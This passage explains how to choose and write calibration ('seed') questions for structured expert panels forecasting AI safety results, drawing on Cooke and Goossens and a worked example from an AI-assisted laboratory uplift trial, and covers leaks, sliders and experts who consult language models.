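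For AI safety, a laboratory's own queue of experiments may be easier to use. The analyst could ask for every experiment due to finish between two dates, drop those that fail conditions written down beforehand (for example, that the result is a number and bears on the target question), and draw from the rest at random. If the list has 40 experiments and 26 pass, the analyst might draw 15, expecting about ten to report in time, and record why the other 14 were excluded. If the laboratory instead suggests a few results that would make good questions, it has probably chosen the striking ones.

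Selection can also occur within a study. Most trials report many outcomes, and someone who has seen the results can easily pick one that experts would get wrong. The safest choice is the main outcome that the team registered before it had data.

Cooke and Goossens recommend at least ten seed questions for each subfield a panel covers. A panel that judges both how much chatbots help novices and whether safety training removes hidden behaviours would therefore need about twenty.

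### When to ask

| | Planned or running study | Sealed result | Published but obscure result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could know the answer | Nobody, or a few people with interim data | The authors and anyone they have told | Anyone who searches |
| When the analyst can compute weights | Months or years later | The same day | The same day |
| Main risk | The study changes or never reports | The result leaks, or authors offer only some results | Experts look it up |

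The last row of the nuclear table shows the drawback of waiting for results. The late-health panel judged cancer risks, and the analysts based its seed questions on a follow-up of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The project published the panel's results in December 1997, but the follow-up data were not due until 2001, so Cooke and Goossens still had to give the eight experts equal weight when they wrote their guide in 1999.

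Using sealed results avoids the wait but requires an agreement with the authors. They should deposit the figure with a third party before the experts answer, so that nobody can later suspect them of adjusting the analysis to the forecasts. The agreement also has to cover feedback. Cooke and Goossens insist that experts see their own scores, but this can reveal information about an unpublished result, for example when an expert learns that the answer to question 7 fell below their range. The analyst can use the weights immediately and hold back the individual scores until the paper is out.

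Published but obscure results are the weakest choice, especially now that language models can search the web. If an analyst has to use them, the experts should answer under supervision.

The first two kinds work well together because the analyst can use sealed results to set the weights on the day of the elicitation, then test those weights as results from planned studies come in. If the highly weighted experts also do better on the later results, that is some evidence that the weights reflect skill, at least on questions of that kind.

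### Writing the question

Cooke and Goossens say that a question must ask about a quantity a person could observe and must suit the way experts think about the subject. The programs in the nuclear study describe the width of a plume at distance x as a × xᵇ, where a and b are constants fitted to data. Experts have no intuition for a and b, so the analysts asked how wide the plume would be at several distances and calculated the constants from the answers. An analyst writing AI seeds should likewise ask for the percentage of people who complete a task or of a model's answers that are harmful. An effect estimated by a statistical model that pools several tasks is harder to picture, and its value depends on choices that experts can't see.

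Each question then has three parts. The first states the conditions that the analyst has fixed. The second asks for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the result. The third lists factors the analyst has left open that may affect the result. Cooke and Goossens imagine an expert who learns that cloud covers five eighths of the sky and asks whether the clouds are high or low, which affects how much the sun heats the ground. The analyst should answer that this is unknown, and that the expert's range should allow for both possibilities. In an AI experiment, the analyst would normally fix the model version, the people or prompts, the measure and the analysis, and might leave open how often participants use the model.

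A question about a pending study also has to name the document that will contain the answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models to write 1,499 questions about world events and had an expert check 100 of them after the events. Three had no valid answer, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the named source never published the figure. The estimated rate of such questions was about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions. Questions about experiments may lack a valid answer more often, since a research team can change its plans in more ways than a statistical agency can.

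The rules for such changes should be in writing before anyone answers:

- If the team abandons the study before collecting data, the question is void.
- If the team finishes but doesn't publish, the authors give the analyst the figure privately.
- If the team changes the analysis, the planned version decides the answer, and the question is void only if the authors can't produce it.
- If the result is late, the analyst computes weights without it and adds it to the later test.

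The second rule guards against publication bias. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so voiding the questions about every unpublished study would leave seeds in which interventions work unusually often, and experts who overrate interventions would look more accurate than they are.

Cooke and Goossens also recommend a dry run with one or two people who know the field and are not on the panel. This is worth doing even for questions that seem clear. Bosse and colleagues ran automated checks for ambiguity on their generated questions, but outside forecasters still judged 12 of a sample of 149 to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Settling the answers afterwards takes comparatively little time, about 13 minutes per question when a person does it carefully.

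Analysts also have to decide how much background to give. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023) asked 280 experts to forecast the effects of a programme in which Pakistani politicians sent recorded phone messages to voters. The average forecast was often more than five times the actual effect. Asking experts first how many people would answer the phone, which might have reminded them that such programmes reach few people, did not lower their forecasts of the effect. News that a pilot had failed changed the forecasts only of people who claimed no expertise in the subject. Background facts can therefore affect some panelists and not others, so the fairest course is to give everyone the same ones.

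The experts in that study also misjudged participation by about 25 points, underestimating how many people would answer the call and overestimating how many would reply to the politician's question. A seed question about participation can therefore reveal errors other than general optimism about the treatment.

### A worked question from the Active Site trial

For the uplift trial in Cambridge, a short version of the question would be "What percentage of the group with language models will complete all three core tasks?" A version that an analyst could score would be longer:

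> From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 77 people with minimal laboratory experience will have 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They may use the internet and any model that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI offers during the trial, without safety classifiers. They will get safety training and a short course on using language models, but no teaching in laboratory methods. What percentage of the 77 will complete all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production), counting dropouts as not completing them? The answer is the figure in the trial's first public report. Forecasts should reflect uncertainty about which models will come out during the trial and how much participants will use them.

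The clause about dropouts matters because Hong and colleagues report results both for everyone assigned to a group and for only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. In the group with models, 68.8% of all participants succeeded at cell culture, compared with 79.7% of those who attended at least 35 sessions. Even a yes-or-no question could have two answers, because the models' advantage in cell culture was statistically significant in that smaller group (p = 0.025) but not among all participants (p = 0.059).

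The answer to the worked question is 5.2%, or four people out of 77. Each additional success would have added 1.3 percentage points. Suppose expert V gave quantiles of 1%, 6% and 18%, and expert W gave 6%, 15% and 30%. The table shows which of each expert's four bins in Cooke's method the answer would fall into for slightly different numbers of successes.

| Successes | Result | Expert V | Expert W |
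|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 5% quantile to median | Below 5% quantile |
| 4 (actual) | 5.2% | 5% quantile to median | Below 5% quantile |
| 5 | 6.5% | Median to 95% quantile | 5% quantile to median |
| 6 | 7.8% | Median to 95% quantile | 5% quantile to median |

V's answer falls in a middle bin in every row, but W's changes from a miss to a hit if one more volunteer succeeds, which could easily happen by chance. If the true success rate for people like these were exactly 5.2%, five or more would succeed in about 37% of repeat trials.

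The effect on W's weight can be large. Suppose W has answered nine other seeds, with two results below the 5% quantile, three in each of the middle bins and one above the 95% quantile. W's statistical accuracy over the ten seeds is about 0.06 if the trial has four successes and about 0.31 if it has five, so one volunteer's success would multiply W's weight by about five. Cooke (2021), in *Building on Foundations*, says that removing a single seed typically changes an expert's score by a factor of two or three. Analysts can check how much the panel's answer to the target question depends on any one study by leaving out each study in turn.

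Experts are forecasting the reported figure, which can differ from the underlying rate by chance, and they can only work out by how much if the question gives the size of the group. Someone who knew for certain that the underlying rate was 6% should expect between two and eight successes about 90% of the time. Their range should therefore run from about 3% to 10%, and a narrower one would be overconfident.

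Despite sampling error, this question can still separate experts who differ a lot. Its standard error is about 2.5 points, while superforecasters and virologists gave medians of 16% and 40%, respectively, for this group. A question about the gap between the two groups of volunteers is closer to most target questions, but its standard error is about 3.8 points and experts' answers are closer together. A question about the ratio is even noisier, and barely separates an expert who expected the models to double the success rate from one who expected no effect.

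Analysts can reduce the problem by choosing studies with more participants, or outcomes that are common enough to give stable percentages. This is easier with experiments on models, since researchers can often run a model thousands of times for little money.

### Several questions from one trial

The Forecasting Research Institute's 12 questions about the Active Site trial overlap. The same 153 people attempted all the tasks, in the same laboratory and with the same models. The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failing every task they had not completed, so an expert who didn't foresee the dropouts would guess too high on several questions at once. Some answers also limit others. For example, since 16% of the group with models succeeded at molecular cloning, no more than 16% of that group could have completed all three core tasks.

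Cooke and Goossens allow several seeds from one experiment, provided that there are enough other experiments to keep the seeds reasonably independent. A standard formula for averages of related items gives a rough count. If k questions come from one trial, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent questions, where c is the correlation between an expert's hits and misses on two questions from the same trial. This c is usually lower than the correlation between the errors themselves, because a hit or a miss records only part of an error. Nobody has measured c for trials of this kind. With an assumed value of 0.3, the count for 12 questions depends on how the analyst spreads them.

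| Source of the 12 questions | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|
| 12 trials, one question each | 12 |
| 4 trials, three questions each | 7.5 |
| 1 trial, 12 questions | 2.8 |

Suppose that, of the true answers to 12 questions, five fall below an expert's 5% quantile, four between there and the median, and three between the median and the 95% quantile. If the questions come from 12 trials, the expert's statistical accuracy is about 0.002, which is strong evidence of overestimation. If they all come from one trial, replacing 12 with 2.8 in the formula gives about 0.31, and the same results could reflect one piece of bad luck. Additional questions from a trial are still worth asking because they take little effort and show where an expert went wrong. But two or three per trial capture most of the benefit, so the analyst should look for another trial before writing a fourth question.

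### Units, examples and sliders

Small features of a survey could also change the answers. DellaVigna and colleagues tested four such features, assigned at random, in their pilot, in which 106 forecasters made 772 forecasts about three trials. The trials concerned home visits to encourage HIV testing in Mozambique, training for entrepreneurship teachers in Rwanda, and transfers of cash, assets and food support in Burkina Faso. The researchers converted all forecasts to standard deviations (SD) of the outcome.

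| Feature | Versions | Average forecast (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size in the worked example | 0.1 or 0.3 SD | 0.16 or 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Units | Natural units or SD | 0.16 or 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Way of answering | Typed or slider | 0.16 or 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Ends of the slider | ±0.5 or ±1.0 SD | 0.12 or 0.21 | Below 0.01 |

Only the slider's range affected the forecasts, and the wider range raised the average by three quarters. The whole distribution shifted, and only one person using the narrow slider chose its maximum, so the narrow slider wasn't simply cutting off high forecasts. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the ends of the slider as a hint about plausible answers or anchored on them.

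For seed questions, this is a reason to have experts type their answers. With a slider, part of an expert's score would reflect the analyst's guess about the range of plausible results, and an analyst who knew the result might unintentionally set the ends around it. However, typed forecasts varied more (a standard deviation of 0.25, against 0.16 for sliders) and can contain typing errors, though an analyst can catch most of these errors by asking experts to confirm any unusual entry. If a slider is unavoidable, its ends should be the same for every expert and on every comparable question, such as 0 to 100 for percentages.

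Given the finding about units, the analyst can ask for a result in whatever form the study will report. But the pilot collected only single best guesses, not quantiles, so it doesn't show whether a slider's endpoints also change the width of people's ranges.

### Experts who already know the result

In a small field, the experts best able to judge a question are often the most likely to have heard the answer. The experimenters know it, and their colleagues, funders, advisers and reviewers may know it too, as may anyone who has seen a draft or a private talk. Hiding the source helps a little. Cooke and Goossens advise against naming the experimenter during the elicitation, because experts tend to be familiar with current experiments, but recommend recording the name for later review. In AI safety, however, a precise description of the design may be enough to identify the team.

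A better protection is to ask the authors for a list of everyone who has seen the result, and to ask each expert to mark any question they have inside knowledge about. Experts should be able to skip a question without giving a reason, since reviewers may have promised not to reveal what they are reviewing. Authors should not answer questions about their own studies.

Cooke and Goossens score every expert as if they had answered only as many seed questions as the expert who answered the fewest, so one person's skipped questions can make everyone's scores less informative. On their panel on radiation doses inside the body, one expert answered all 55 seeds and another only 28, so everyone was scored as if they had answered 28. A panel of AI researchers that starts with ten seeds could quickly fall to an effective six. Adding a few spare questions from laboratories with no ties to the panel makes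 this less likely.

An analyst who knows a result can also leak it through the wording of a question or a reaction to an answer. Cooke and Goossens therefore recommend that the analyst not know the answers during the elicitation. This is easy to arrange with sealed results, because the third party who holds them can wait to release them until the last expert has finished.

Leaks can be hard to detect from the scores. An expert who knew all ten answers and gave each one as the median would get a statistical accuracy of only about 0.001, because Cooke's method would put all ten in the bin below the median. An expert with the same knowledge who set the median slightly below half of the answers and slightly above the other half would score about 0.55, and very narrow ranges would also give them a very high information score. The warning sign is a range on one question that is far narrower than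 the same person's ranges on similar questions. An honest expert may have a good reason for a narrow range, so the analyst should ask for a written explanation of each answer, which the nuclear panels gave routinely.

### Experts who ask a language model

Language models have outperformed experts at choosing the real result in neuroscience and, less clearly, the better idea in AI research. An expert who consults one may therefore score well regardless of their own skill. The analyst can ban AI help and enforce the ban by holding the session in person or over video, on a computer that blocks AI tools, as Active Site did for its internet-only group. Cooke says an individual session must not last more than four hours, so supervising a whole panel is practical.

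Banning AI models on the seed questions makes sense only if experts will also answer the target questions without them. If experts will use models on the target questions, the seeds should allow them too, because the scores are supposed to predict performance under the same conditions. In that case the analyst should give everyone the same model and record what it forecasts on its own. An expert who copies the model's answers adds nothing to the panel, so the analyst can count the model's forecast once instead of once for each expert who copied it.

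Running a model on the questions beforehand is useful under either rule. If the model predicts a result closely, the answer may have been in its training data, or the question may be easy to work out from published patterns. The analyst can then drop the question, provided the rule for dropping it was set before anyone saw the panel's answers. Whoever runs the model should give it only the question, never the sealed result, and should use a service that doesn't keep or train on what users type.
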